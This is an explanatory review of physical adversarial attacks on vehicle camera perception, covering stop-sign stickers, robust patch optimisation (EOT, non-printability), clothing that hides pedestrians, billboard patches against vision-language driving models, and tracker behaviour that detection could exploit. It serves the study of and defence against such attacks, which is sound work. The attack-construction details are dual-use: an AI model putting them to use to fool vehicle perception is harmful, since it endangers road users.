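# Physical adversarial attacks on camera-based perception and their detection from image sequences

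## Cameras, image sequences and the difference between digital and physical attacks

A physical adversarial attack is a change to the scene in front of a camera that makes the camera's software misread it. The change can be a sticker, a printed patch, a texture, a screen or a projected image. Road vehicles are the usual example, though drones and robots depend on the same kind of software. A moving vehicle photographs an object many times as it approaches, so a program can compare those images, or the results computed from them, and raise an alarm when they are inconsistent.

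A few black and white rectangles stuck on a stop sign can make a neural network that reads road signs output "Speed Limit 45", although a human driver would see a vandalised stop sign and stop. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* with a smartphone camera mounted on a car. They began recording about 250 feet from the sign, drove towards it at up to 20 miles per hour, and gave every tenth image to a network they had trained on American road signs. The network labelled the clean sign correctly in every sampled image, but it output "Speed Limit 45" in 84.8% of the sampled images of the stickered sign.

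That result concerns only the network's labels. The team cropped the sign out of each image by hand, the network covered just 17 types of sign, and the labels did not affect any car's braking.

### From the camera to the brakes

In a vehicle, several programs process the camera's images before the vehicle acts on them. The camera produces a time-ordered sequence of images called frames. An object detector, which is a neural network, draws boxes around the objects in each frame and gives each box a class label ("car", "person", "stop sign") and a confidence score. For road signs, a second network, called a classifier, may then take the cropped sign and output one label for it. A tracker links the boxes that belong to the same object across frames into a sequence called a track. Four numbers describe each box: the two coordinates of its centre, its height and its width. The planner uses the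 labels and tracks to predict where the objects will move, and then chooses a path. A control module turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking.

In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of review common in computer security), Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) surveyed 48 studies of attacks on this chain. They point out that each module relies on the previous module's output being correct. If the object detector mistakes a car for a person, the planner therefore plans for a person.

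*Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) describes an industry trend towards end-to-end networks, which turn camera images directly into driving commands. Such a network may not produce bounding boxes or object labels along the way, which would leave a check for attacks with less to compare.

A vehicle approaching a sign captures many images of it. In *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data*, Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues (2023) write the images of one sign as a sequence $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_t$ and ask whether the newest image shows a manipulated object, given all the earlier ones. They optimistically assume a tracker that never confuses two objects. Repeated images make the attacker's task harder. Eykholt and colleagues expected a vehicle to take a vote over several frames before acting, and trackers likewise wait for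 repeated evidence before they confirm a new object or delete an old one, so a sticker that works from only one spot is of little use. Each new frame also gives the defender another chance to detect the attack.

### Why a small change can alter the output

The basic attack is an optimisation problem in which the unknown is a change to the input:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

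Here $x$ is the image, written as a list of numbers with one entry for each colour channel of each pixel, and the change $\delta$ is a list of the same length. The network $f$ has learned weights $\theta$, and $y$ is the correct label. The loss $L$ grows as the network's output moves away from $y$. The norm $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the change, which the attacker must keep to at most $\varepsilon$. With $p=\infty$ the norm is the largest change to any single entry, and with $p=2$ it is the square root of the summed squares of the changes. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label, such as "Speed Limit 45", replaces $y$ with that label and minimises the loss instead.

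The attack uses much the same calculation as training a network, but it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss, instead of adjusting the weights to lower it.

A tiny $\delta$ can be enough because small changes across many pixels can add up to a large change in the network's output. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave this classic explanation, which simple arithmetic can illustrate. Suppose a network computed the score for a label by multiplying each entry of the image by a weight and adding up the products. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries. Let every weight have magnitude 0.01, let the entries run from 0 to 1, and change each entry by 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. If the attacker matches the sign of each step to the sign of its weight, every step raises the score,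 for a total rise of about 5.9. Classifiers turn scores into probabilities exponentially, so that rise multiplies the odds in favour of the label by more than 300. Random steps of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically move the score by about 0.015. In a real test, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the output of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, with a change the size of that smallest step.

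Deep networks are not simple sums, and later researchers have looked for a fuller explanation. One proposal from 2019 is that networks rely on patterns that predict the label in ordinary images but that a small change can erase. A more recent explanation, from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, starts from the observation that a network often represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions. The concepts share dimensions, so activating one also slightly activates others. This interference stays small in ordinary images, which activate few concepts at once, but an attacker can choose a change that makes it add up. In small synthetic networks, the changes found by a standard attack closely matched the direction this explanation predicts, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the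 same direction and random changes score 0.

The two proposals may fit together. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained toy networks to reconstruct lists of 100 features, 70 of which were deliberately weak. When the training included attacked inputs, the networks stopped representing exactly those 70. None of this settles the question for large vision models. Gorton and Lewis (2025), who favour the second proposal, wrote in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that there was still no consensus on the mechanism. Attackers can optimise adversarial inputs without knowing which proposal is correct.

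An attack can also change only part of the image. In the toy sum above, changing 2% of the entries by 0.5 each moves the score by about 15, more than the invisible change to all of them. An adversarial patch is a pattern confined to one part of the image, usually with no limit on how visible it is. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) cites an attack that cut a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to 0% with a 42-by-42-pixel square in 299-by-299-pixel images, about 2% of the area. That attack fitted its patch to each image. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues made a patch that works in any scene. A classifier labelled their photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a printed sticker of the patch beside the banana, the classifier output "toaster"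 with 99% confidence.

### Where the attacker interferes

An attacker can change the scene before the camera records it (a physical attack), how the camera records it (a sensor attack), or the pixel values after the camera has recorded them (a digital attack).

| | What the attacker must reach | Which changes are possible | What a limit on pixel change means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital attack | The image data on its way to the network | Any pixel, and a different change in each frame | A stand-in for "a person would not notice" |
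| Physical attack | The object or its surroundings | A confined area, in colours that can be printed, shown or projected | Very little; area, position and colour are the real limits |
| Sensor attack | The camera, or a place from which light, sound or radio waves reach it | Whatever the optics and electronics make of the signal | Very little; the signal and the camera set the limits |

A digital attacker has the most freedom but needs the least plausible kind of access to a vehicle. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) excludes digital attacks from its threat model because an attacker who can rewrite the camera's images inside the car can probably also rewrite the object detector's output or the driving decision, which makes the problem ordinary computer intrusion. Still, the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists a digital attack that intercepts camera data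 before the operating system processes it.

Physical attackers have much less freedom than digital attackers. They cannot control the background behind a sign, which changes as the car moves, and printers reproduce some colours badly. Eykholt and colleagues note that the camera hardware also limits how faint a physical change can be, because the camera has to register it.

Sensor attacks target different parts of the camera. Man and colleagues mention shining light into the lens to create ghost images, using sound waves to disturb the stabiliser, and attacking the rolling shutter, which exposes an image row by row. The review *SoK* (2025), which covers sensor attacks on vehicles, cites an attack that injects a traffic sign by exploiting the colour filter array, the mosaic of filters through which a sensor records colour.

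A few attacks fall between digital and physical. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker placed on the camera rather than on the object, and *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) deals with passive optical attacks on the camera side. Both are physical, like a patch, but a mark on the lens stays at the same pixels while the scene moves behind it, whereas a sticker on a sign moves through the image with the sign.

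### Why a patch need not be invisible

Much of the early work on digital attacks required changes that nobody could see, which is the wrong requirement for a patch. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need a change people could not distinguish from the original, and found no convincing example. Nobody inspects the camera frames while a car is driving. Brown and colleagues add that people who do notice a patch may take it for art.

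The norm of a change to an image is a poor measure of how visible the change is. Hardly anyone will notice if a whole image is shifted sideways by one pixel, yet for most images the norm of that change is large.

Gilmer and colleagues add that an adversarial stop sign takes effort and expertise to make and may fail on the network in the actual car, whereas putting a bag over the sign or knocking it over takes neither and works every time. This is a fair objection to much of the research on stop signs, but I don't think it is a decisive one against studying stickers.

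A fallen sign is missing for human drivers too, so somebody will report it, whereas a stickered sign fails only for machines. The two attacks also need different remedies. Images of a fallen sign show the scene accurately, so comparing frames cannot expose the attack. The car needs another way to cope with missing signs, and it would need one even without attacks because wind also blows signs over.

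Looking harmless still helps an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues grant that a less noticeable change may last longer before somebody removes it, and is easier to deny. Eykholt and colleagues shaped their stickers to resemble graffiti for this reason. (Lopez Pellicer and colleagues describe those stickers as virtually imperceptible. They are plainly visible black and white blocks.)

Defences designed for small pixel changes can work poorly against physical attacks. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) tested two leading defences of this kind on stickered stop signs. Adversarial training uses attacked images whose changes stay within a limit $\varepsilon$ to train a network. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label. Against the stronger sticker attacks, the best adversarially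 trained network stayed below 50% accuracy, and smoothing reached slightly more than 60%. In a face recognition test, smoothing's accuracy fell below 20% against adversarial patterns on eyeglass frames, which covered 6.5% of the pixels.

The same networks did much better against the small changes they had trained on, so Wu and colleagues attribute their weakness against physical attacks to the mismatch between the two kinds of attack. This is plausible, because a typical training limit in their tests was 8 steps on a scale of 255, while a black sticker on a white letter changes a pixel by nearly the whole scale. Networks trained instead on images containing an adversarial rectangle were markedly more robust to the physical attacks. However, the researchers simulated all the stickers on digital images, so the attacks did not have to work after printing or from different viewpoints.

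### Goals, access and rates

Attacks on object detectors have three common goals. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object, such as a stop sign, so a car might drive through a junction without stopping. A creation attack makes the detector report a false object, such as an image of a person projected onto the road. A misclassification attack makes the detector give a real object the wrong label. Man and colleagues give the example of a car that stops on a highway because its software labels the car ahead as a person. Misclassification is targeted if the attacker wants a specific wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

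Attackers also differ in what they know. With white-box access, they have the network's internals, including its weights, and can solve the optimisation above directly. Without those internals, they have only black-box access. They may send the system images and observe its outputs, or build the attack on other networks and hope that it transfers. Brown and colleagues optimised a patch on four classifiers and found that it still worked on a fifth, though black-box patches had to be larger. On a third-party phone app, their printed patch had some effect only when it filled a significant fraction of the image. Researchers often assume white-box access. Eykholt and colleagues reason that an attacker could reverse-engineer a close copy of a vehicle's network, and that a defence should face the strongest opponent. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and optimises against it.

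Three rates describe the results. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. The other two rates apply to an attack detector, a separate check that decides whether somebody has manipulated the input or output of perception. Its true positive rate is the share of attacks that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean cases that it flags.

Suppose researchers drive past a stickered stop sign 10 times and past a clean one 100 times, and sample 20 frames on each drive. The classifier outputs the attacker's label in 120 of the 200 stickered frames. That label wins a majority vote on 7 of the 10 stickered drives, and the car fails to stop on 4. The attack success rate is then 60% if the goal concerns a frame, 70% if it concerns a track and 40% if it concerns the vehicle's behaviour. If the attack detector raises an alarm on 9 of the stickered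 drives and 5 of the clean ones, its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 5%.

Reported rates also depend on which cases a study counts. Eykholt and colleagues count a frame only if the network labels the matching clean image correctly, so that they do not attribute the network's ordinary mistakes to the stickers. In the example above, some of the 9 alarms may come from drives on which the attack failed. A study that counts only successful attacks would report a different true positive rate from the same drives.

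### Pixels, outputs and behaviour

Because a printed patch is a fixed pattern on a real surface, it grows, shifts and tilts in the image just as the sign beneath it does when a car approaches. Optical flow, the estimated motion of each pixel from one frame to the next, therefore looks the same for a patch as for any poster. Man and colleagues make this objection to an earlier attack detector that searches video for breaks in the flow. Such breaks can reveal digital noise that an attacker recomputes for every frame, but a patch that works in any scene can keep the flow consistent. Inconsistent pixels are still a useful sign of other attacks, since a screen or projector can change its picture between frames and a mark on the lens does not move with the scene.

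The network's output can still change with the viewing angle. Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign to make a second classifier output "Speed Limit 80", and photographed it from 15 positions. At 10 feet, seen head-on, the output was "Speed Limit 80" with 98% confidence. From 15 degrees to the side it was "Stop" with 75%, and from 30 degrees it was "Speed Limit 80" again. A check that compares labels over time could catch these changes, even though the sign stayed the same and the pixels are consistent between images.

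A label can also stay the same in every frame and still conflict with the shape and motion of the object's track. If a detector labels a car with a screen on its back as a "person" in every frame, the car's bounding box is still wide and low, and the car still keeps pace with highway traffic.

Some attacks leave very little evidence of any kind in an image sequence. Eykholt and colleagues covered a whole stop sign with a subtly altered printed poster. The first classifier output "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 positions and in every sampled frame of the drive-by test, so there was no change of label to detect. Motion doesn't reveal the attack either, because the poster moves in the images as a real surface does, and speed limit signs and stop signs are both stationary. Across the 15 positions, only the confidence score varied, between 57% and 93%.

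## How an adversarial object is made to work from many distances and angles

Most patterns that fool a network in one image stop working once they are printed and the camera moves, because the attacker fitted them to one exact set of pixel values that the camera never records again.

When a car is twice as far from a sign, each camera pixel covers four times as much of the sign's surface, so fine black and white detail blends into grey. Viewing the sign from the side narrows the pattern, shade and headlights shift its colours, and motion blurs it. The printer also replaces colours it can't produce with the nearest ones it can, and the camera sharpens, compresses and colour-corrects the image before the network receives it.

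### The dispute over stop signs

In 2016, researchers showed that a printed adversarial image could still fool a classifier when photographed with a phone. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, objected that such photographs were taken from one short distance, whereas a camera on a moving car captures an object from many distances.

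Researchers altered images of stop signs with three standard attacks, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Their main target was YOLO, an object detector that divides the image into a grid and predicts the boxes and labels for all the cells at once. With one of the attacks, YOLO found the altered signs in 29% of the photographs at 0.5 metres, against 65% for clean prints. At 1.5 metres the rates were 27% and 28%, so the effect had almost disappeared. A coarser pattern, optimised against a road-sign classifier, was more effective from further away. It reduced the recognition rate to 70% of the clean-print rate at 0.5 metres and to 23% of the clean-print rate at 1.5 metres.

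Lu and colleagues also fixed printed signs over a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. In one run, YOLO output "sports ball" in two frames and "stop sign" in all the others. They concluded that a simple majority vote over frames would correct such errors, and that adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

The evidence was too limited to support that conclusion. All the patterns came from methods that consider a single view, so the tests showed a weakness in those methods rather than a limit on what attackers can do. YOLO also missed 72% of the clean prints at 1.5 metres, so any attack could have had little measurable effect at that distance. The criticism of testing from one position was sound, though, and later studies of physical attacks generally vary the distance and angle.

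The stickers made by Eykholt and colleagues seemed to refute the sceptics, since they kept working during a drive. The sceptics replied in October 2017 with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017). They ran two object detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the images and videos of the stickered signs. Faster R-CNN first proposes boxes and then labels each one. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

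Lu and colleagues attributed this to the hand-cropping. Cropping a sign tightly in every frame and resizing it to 32 by 32 pixels removes most of the change in size and angle before the network receives the image. An object detector has to place its own boxes, and it does so imprecisely, so the pattern appears in a different part of the box each time. The detector can also use the sign's surroundings, which the crop removes.

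Eykholt and colleagues later tested part of this objection with looser, partly random crops. On average, their first classifier still output the attacker's label in 70% of the images and any wrong label in 90%. For the second classifier, the figures were 60% and 100%. Tight cropping had therefore helped the attack but did not fully explain its success, though this test still used only classifiers.

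In December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, who had earlier been sceptical of such attacks, reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that they had built physical objects that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, although this required large changes to the objects. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) extended the earlier sticker method to make object detectors miss a stop sign covered by a poster or stickers. It also introduced stickers that made detectors report stop signs where none existed. *ShapeShifter* (2018) describes an attack on Faster R-CNN that uses altered stop signs. A person would probably notice the alterations but would still recognise the stop signs.

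Object detectors are harder to fool than classifiers, so the attacker needs a more visible pattern. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) points out that such a pattern is hard to hide on a traffic sign, because the sign is so plain that almost any addition stands out.

### Optimising for the average view

The solution was to include the changing views in the optimisation itself. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called this expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker solves

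$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^*\mid t(x'))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big]<\varepsilon$$

$x$ is the original image or surface and $x'$ is the altered one. A transformation $t$ turns $x'$ into the image the network would receive from one viewpoint, which may be smaller, rotated, darker or noisier. $T$ is the range of such views, with a probability for each, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. $P(y^*\mid t(x'))$ is the probability the network assigns to the attacker's label $y^*$ in that view. The constraint limits the average difference $d$ between the altered and original objects, measured after the transformation.

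The program cannot compute this average over every possible view, so it estimates it. At each step it draws a new batch of random views, calculates which change to the pattern would raise the average for that batch, and makes a small change in that direction. The calculation has to run backwards through the transformation, from the image to the surface. This is fairly easy for a textured object because, once the pose and light are fixed, each pixel of the rendered image is a weighted sum of points on the texture plus a constant, so $t(x)=Mx+b$ for a known matrix $M$ and background $b$.

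A small example shows why averaging changes the choice of pattern. Take a printed strip of eight cells, each black or white. One camera pixel covers one cell when the car is near, two at a middle distance and four when it is far away. The strip can have fine stripes, which alternate black and white, or broad blocks, with four black cells followed by four white ones. Suppose that, at full contrast, the stripes raise the network's score for the wrong label by 10 points and the blocks raise it by 6, and that a rise of 5 points is enough to change the label. From the middle distance outwards, each pixel covers equal amounts of black and white on the striped strip, so the camera records plain grey and the stripes add nothing to the score.

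| | Near | Middle | Far | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine stripes | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Broad blocks | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

An attacker who considers only the near view prints the stripes, which flip the label in one frame out of three, too few to change the result of a majority vote. If the attacker instead averages over the three distances, they print the blocks, which flip the label in all three frames.

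The result depends on the mix of views in the average. If the near view made up 80% of the average, the stripes would score 8 and the blocks 6, so the optimisation would again produce the stripes. The logarithm in the real objective partly protects against this by heavily penalising any view in which the target label is very unlikely.

In simulation, Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs to make a standard classifier give each one a randomly chosen target label. The classifier output that label for 96.4% of randomly rotated, resized, shifted, brightened and noisy copies. The team then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with optimised surfaces, adding random colour errors to the transformations because the printer reproduced colours inaccurately. They photographed the turtle 100 times while moving around it. The classifier output the target label, "rifle", for 82 of the photographs,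 another wrong label for 16 and a kind of turtle for 2. For the baseball, it output the target label, "espresso", in 59 of 100 photographs.

The simulated camera distance for the turtle varied only between 2.5 and 3.0 units, whereas a road sign's image becomes eight times as wide as a car approaches from 40 feet to 5 feet. A wider range of views generally requires a more visible change to the object, and EOT does not guarantee that the attack will work from views outside that range.

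### The objective behind the stop-sign stickers

Eykholt and colleagues developed a related method, robust physical perturbations, for a real sign that stays where it is. It searches for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,\|M\cdot\delta\|_p\;+\;\mathrm{NPS}\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\Big[J\big(f_\theta(x_i+T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)\Big]$$

The last term, the target-label loss, pushes the network's output toward the attacker's label $y^*$, such as "Speed Limit 45". $J$ measures how far the output is from $y^*$, and the optimisation averages it over images $x_i$ of the sign. These include real photographs taken at different distances, angles and light levels, and copies that Eykholt and colleagues cropped, brightened or distorted by computer. They wanted real photographs because simulated views can miss physical effects. Athalye and colleagues reply that collecting them is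 laborious and that the approach has no obvious extension to three-dimensional objects.

The mask $M$ (unrelated to the matrix $M$ above) is a grid of ones and zeros that confines the change to chosen parts of the sign. To choose those parts, the team first ran the optimisation with changes allowed anywhere on the sign, but penalised the sum of their sizes, the norm with $p=1$. This penalty pushes most entries to zero and leaves changes only where the network is most sensitive. The team then ran the optimisation again inside a mask over those places. Kaur and colleagues point out that plain black and white stickers are sufficient because the changes are sparse.

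The alignment function $T_i$ fits the pattern to the sign as it appears in photograph $x_i$. If the sign is small and tilted, $T_i$ shrinks and tilts the pattern to match. Without $T_i$, the program would design a pattern that has the same position, size and shape in every photograph, as a mark on the camera lens would.

NPS stands for non-printability score, which penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce:

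$$\mathrm{NPS}=\sum_{\hat p\in R(\delta)}\;\prod_{p'\in P}|\hat p-p'|$$

For each colour $\hat p$ in the pattern, the program computes a penalty by multiplying together the colour's distances from all the printable colours $P$. The penalty is zero if $\hat p$ exactly matches any printable colour. Suppose a printer had only black (0), mid-grey (0.5) and white (1). A patch of mid-grey would have no penalty, while a grey of 0.3 would have a penalty of 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.042, so the optimisation would push it towards a shade the printer has. The first term of the objective limits the total size of the change, and the attacker sets its weight with $\lambda$.

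This objective also depends on average success, so an object can score well and still fail from some positions. One set of stickers, made to look like graffiti reading "LOVE" and "HATE" on a stop sign, produced the label "Speed Limit 45" from 10 of 15 test positions, including all seven at 15 feet or more. At 5 feet, the classifier's outputs from five angles, running from head-on to 60 degrees, were "Stop", "Stop", "Speed Limit 45", "Yield" and "Stop". A car approaching that sign would probably record a steady wrong label and then several contradictory ones. An attack detector that compares labels could use the contradictions, but only very late in the approach.

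### What carries the pattern

The same optimisation can produce a pattern for a sticker, a billboard or a jacket. The object that carries the pattern affects how it changes from frame to frame and determines whether the attacker can still alter it once a car is approaching.

| Carrier | How its image changes as the car approaches | What the attacker can change during the approach |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker or poster on the object | It grows and tilts with the object | Nothing |
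| Free-standing patch, such as a billboard | It grows by itself and shifts relative to the object it is meant to affect | Nothing, unless the panel is a display |
| Texture over a whole object, such as clothing | New parts come into view, and cloth folds | The wearer's direction and posture |
| Screen | It grows and tilts like a poster | The whole picture, at any moment |
| Projection | It follows the surface on which the light falls | The picture, and whether it is there at all |

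A printed pattern has to work throughout the car's approach, so its designer needs a method such as expectation over transformation (EOT). A screen, which could also be mounted on another vehicle, removes much of that difficulty. It could show broad blocks while the car is far away and fine stripes once it is near, so each picture would have to work over only a short range. However, a printed surface could not switch between pictures in this way.

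A projection also leaves nothing behind, but daylight makes it harder to see. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* describes one such attack, called "short-lived adversarial perturbations". The survey also lists road markings and a translucent patch, both of which researchers have tested against Tesla cars.

With a free-standing patch, the attacker does not have to touch the sign or person the patch is meant to hide. But the patch has to influence the network's output for a target in another part of the image, and the distance between the patch and the target keeps changing.

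### Newer patches against object detectors

An attacker rarely knows which network a car uses. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore optimised one patch against two object detectors together, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5 (a later version of YOLO). They pasted the patch onto objects in two standard collections of photographs and measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones.

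Any patch hides part of the object beneath it, so an optimised patch should be compared with a blank one. On MS-COCO, one of the collections, three object detectors scored an average of 50.5 with a white square and 28.3 with the optimised patch. The patch was optimised using only two of the detectors, but it also transferred to the third, SSD, which scored 52.1 with the white square, 37.5 with the best earlier patch and 32.1 with the new one.

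Zhu and colleagues' explanation for this success is less convincing. They credit a scheme that keeps adjusting the weight of each object detector, but removing it changed the SSD score by only 0.1. Removing another component, the classification loss, made the patch more effective against SSD. They also rendered the patch on lorries in CARLA, a driving simulator, and printed and photographed it, but they present those results as pictures without success rates.

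Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *MotionPatch*, filmed a printed pattern and counted the frames. The pattern covers a person's clothes and is meant to hide the wearer from object detectors. They reconstructed 70 recorded street scenes in three dimensions as clouds of small coloured blobs, and sent animated pedestrians along paths through them. They optimised the pattern over these walks, in which limbs swing, parked cars block the view and the light changes from place to place.

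Ordinary EOT treats each view separately, whereas this method also compares neighbouring frames. Let $d$ be the confidence with which the object detector reports the person. For each pair of neighbouring frames in a sequence of $N$, call the larger value $d^{\text{high}}$ and the smaller $d^{\text{low}}$. The extra loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cont}}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=1}^{N-1}\big(d_t^{\text{high}}-d_t^{\text{low}}\big)$$

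The program holds the smaller value fixed, so it can reduce the loss only by lowering the larger one. For example, one sequence of four frames might have confidences of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, and another might have 0.25 in every frame. Both average 0.25, so a plain average does not distinguish them. But if the object detector reports anything above 0.5, it detects the person once in the first sequence and never in the second. The extra loss is 0.4 for the first and zero for the second, so the optimisation now favours the pattern that keeps the person undetected in every frame. A defence that watches for brief reappearances would therefore have fewer of them to detect.

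In rendered scenes, the clothing's per-image success rate averaged 72.9% across three object detectors and three collections of driving scenes. The best of 14 earlier methods reached 43.6%. On YOLOv5, in scenes from the collection used for training, the rate was 85.0%. It fell to 74.5% without the extra loss and to 59.8% without the walking motion.

The team then filmed a person walking in the clothes. YOLOv5 detected the person in 7.5% of the frames by day and 25.4% at night. With competing patterns, it detected the person in more than 20% of the frames by day and at least 55.7% at night. The rate for one competing pattern was 94.1%, so wearing a strange pattern is not enough by itself to hide a person.

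This was a white-box attack on YOLOv5. Against other networks, in rendered scenes, the success rate ranged from 82% for SSD down to 19% for one large vision-language model. (Two of the 15 transfer results, for Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR, are identical to two decimal places to the white-box results for the same networks. One set probably repeats the other by mistake.)

### Patches against planners and vision-language models

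An end-to-end planner may have no object labels to attack, so the attacker has to target the planned path. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) studied four planners that score a fixed set of candidate paths and choose the highest-scoring one. A small change in the scores can make the planner choose a dangerous path instead of a safe one. The attack is therefore optimised to favour paths that surge straight ahead, swerve to the side or brake abruptly.

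The team calls its patch physical, but nobody printed it. They pasted it onto other vehicles in images from NAVSIM, a collection of recorded drives used to test planners, after optimising it with EOT and full access to each planner. These are the shares of cases in which the chosen path led to a collision for which the planner's own car was at fault:

| Planner | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
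|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The patch has a large effect on DiffusionDrive, and the random patch shows that not just any strange object would do the same. It has little effect on GTRS-DP. With the patch, the overall driving score dropped by 3% to 13%. The paper's most striking numbers, such as drops of 39% to 80% in that score, come from a digital attack that computes new noise for every frame. The paper's attack success rate is also a poor measure of the patch's effect, because even the random patch "succeeded" in 42% to 55% of cases.

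Vision-language driving models describe the scene and recommend an action in words. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) attacked three of them, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, without access to their internals. The attack program repeatedly made random changes to a patch, queried the model, and adjusted the patch towards the versions whose answers were closest in meaning to a chosen sentence. In one scene, where a pedestrian was crossing, the chosen sentence was an instruction to accelerate because the road was clear.

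The tests were all run in CARLA, with the patch rendered on a bus shelter or a highway billboard. Over both scenes, the models recommended the attacker's action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames. Without an attack, they recommended an inappropriate action in 3.8% to 6.3%. Unlike the planner study, this one does not show how much an ordinary advertisement in the same place would have affected the recommendations. All three attacks were weak beyond 30 metres and within 5 metres, but strong at the distances where braking decisions have to be made.

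The wrong recommendations also came in long runs, averaging 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames. The frames were half a second apart, so a typical run lasted three to four seconds. That duration is approximate because the reported figures don't fully agree. Fernandez and colleagues report sampling 8 to 12 frames on each approach, but at 85 kilometres per hour a car takes 3.4 seconds to cover the 80 metres from which the billboard is visible, which is long enough for about seven frames.

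LeapVAD's answers contain a contradiction that a defence might exploit. With the patch in place, the model still mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of the frames at the crossing, but it recommended accelerating in 68.4%. Those shares add up to 116.6%, so the model must have done both in at least 16.6% of the frames.

In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) also used CARLA to test whether a patch made for one of these models works on the others. At the crossing, the patches succeeded in 71.7% to 84.4% of frames against the model they were made for, and in 58.3% to 72.1% against another model. The patch made for LeapVAD did about as well against OmniDrive (72.1%) as against LeapVAD (71.7%). Each rate comes from only five runs, or about 40 to 60 frames, so differences of a few points between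 models mean little. But the success rates against other models are much too high to be an accident of sampling, and an attacker could evidently prepare a patch using a public model without knowing which of the three a car uses.

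## What tracking and memory do to errors in single frames

Most of the success rates so far count frames, but a car does not normally act on a single frame. Trackers wait for repeated evidence before they add or drop an object, because object detectors make mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. (Some newer networks combine features from several frames internally, which gives an attacker a different target.)

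### How a track begins and ends

Two settings control this behaviour. The hit count, $H$, is the number of consecutive frames in which the detector must find a new object before the tracker starts a track for it. The reserved age, $R$, is the number of consecutive frames without a matching box after which the tracker deletes the track. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites recommended values of 0.2 seconds for the hit count and two seconds for the reserved age, or $H=6$ and $R=60$ at 30 frames per second.

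The tracker typically uses a Kalman filter, which stores an estimated position and velocity for each object. For every new frame, the filter moves each box according to its estimated velocity. The tracker then looks for a detected box that overlaps the predicted one, measuring overlap as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If it finds a match, the filter shifts its estimates part of the way towards the detected box. Otherwise, the track continues along its predicted path until the reserved age runs out.

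A stop sign that the detector has missed for 59 frames is therefore still in the tracker's output. To remove it, a hiding attack has to succeed 60 times in a row. If the attack hides the sign in each frame with probability $p$, and the misses are independent, the chance of that is $p^{60}$:

| Success per frame | Chance of 6 misses in a row | Chance of 60 misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 0.2% |
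| 98% | 89% | 30% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 94% |

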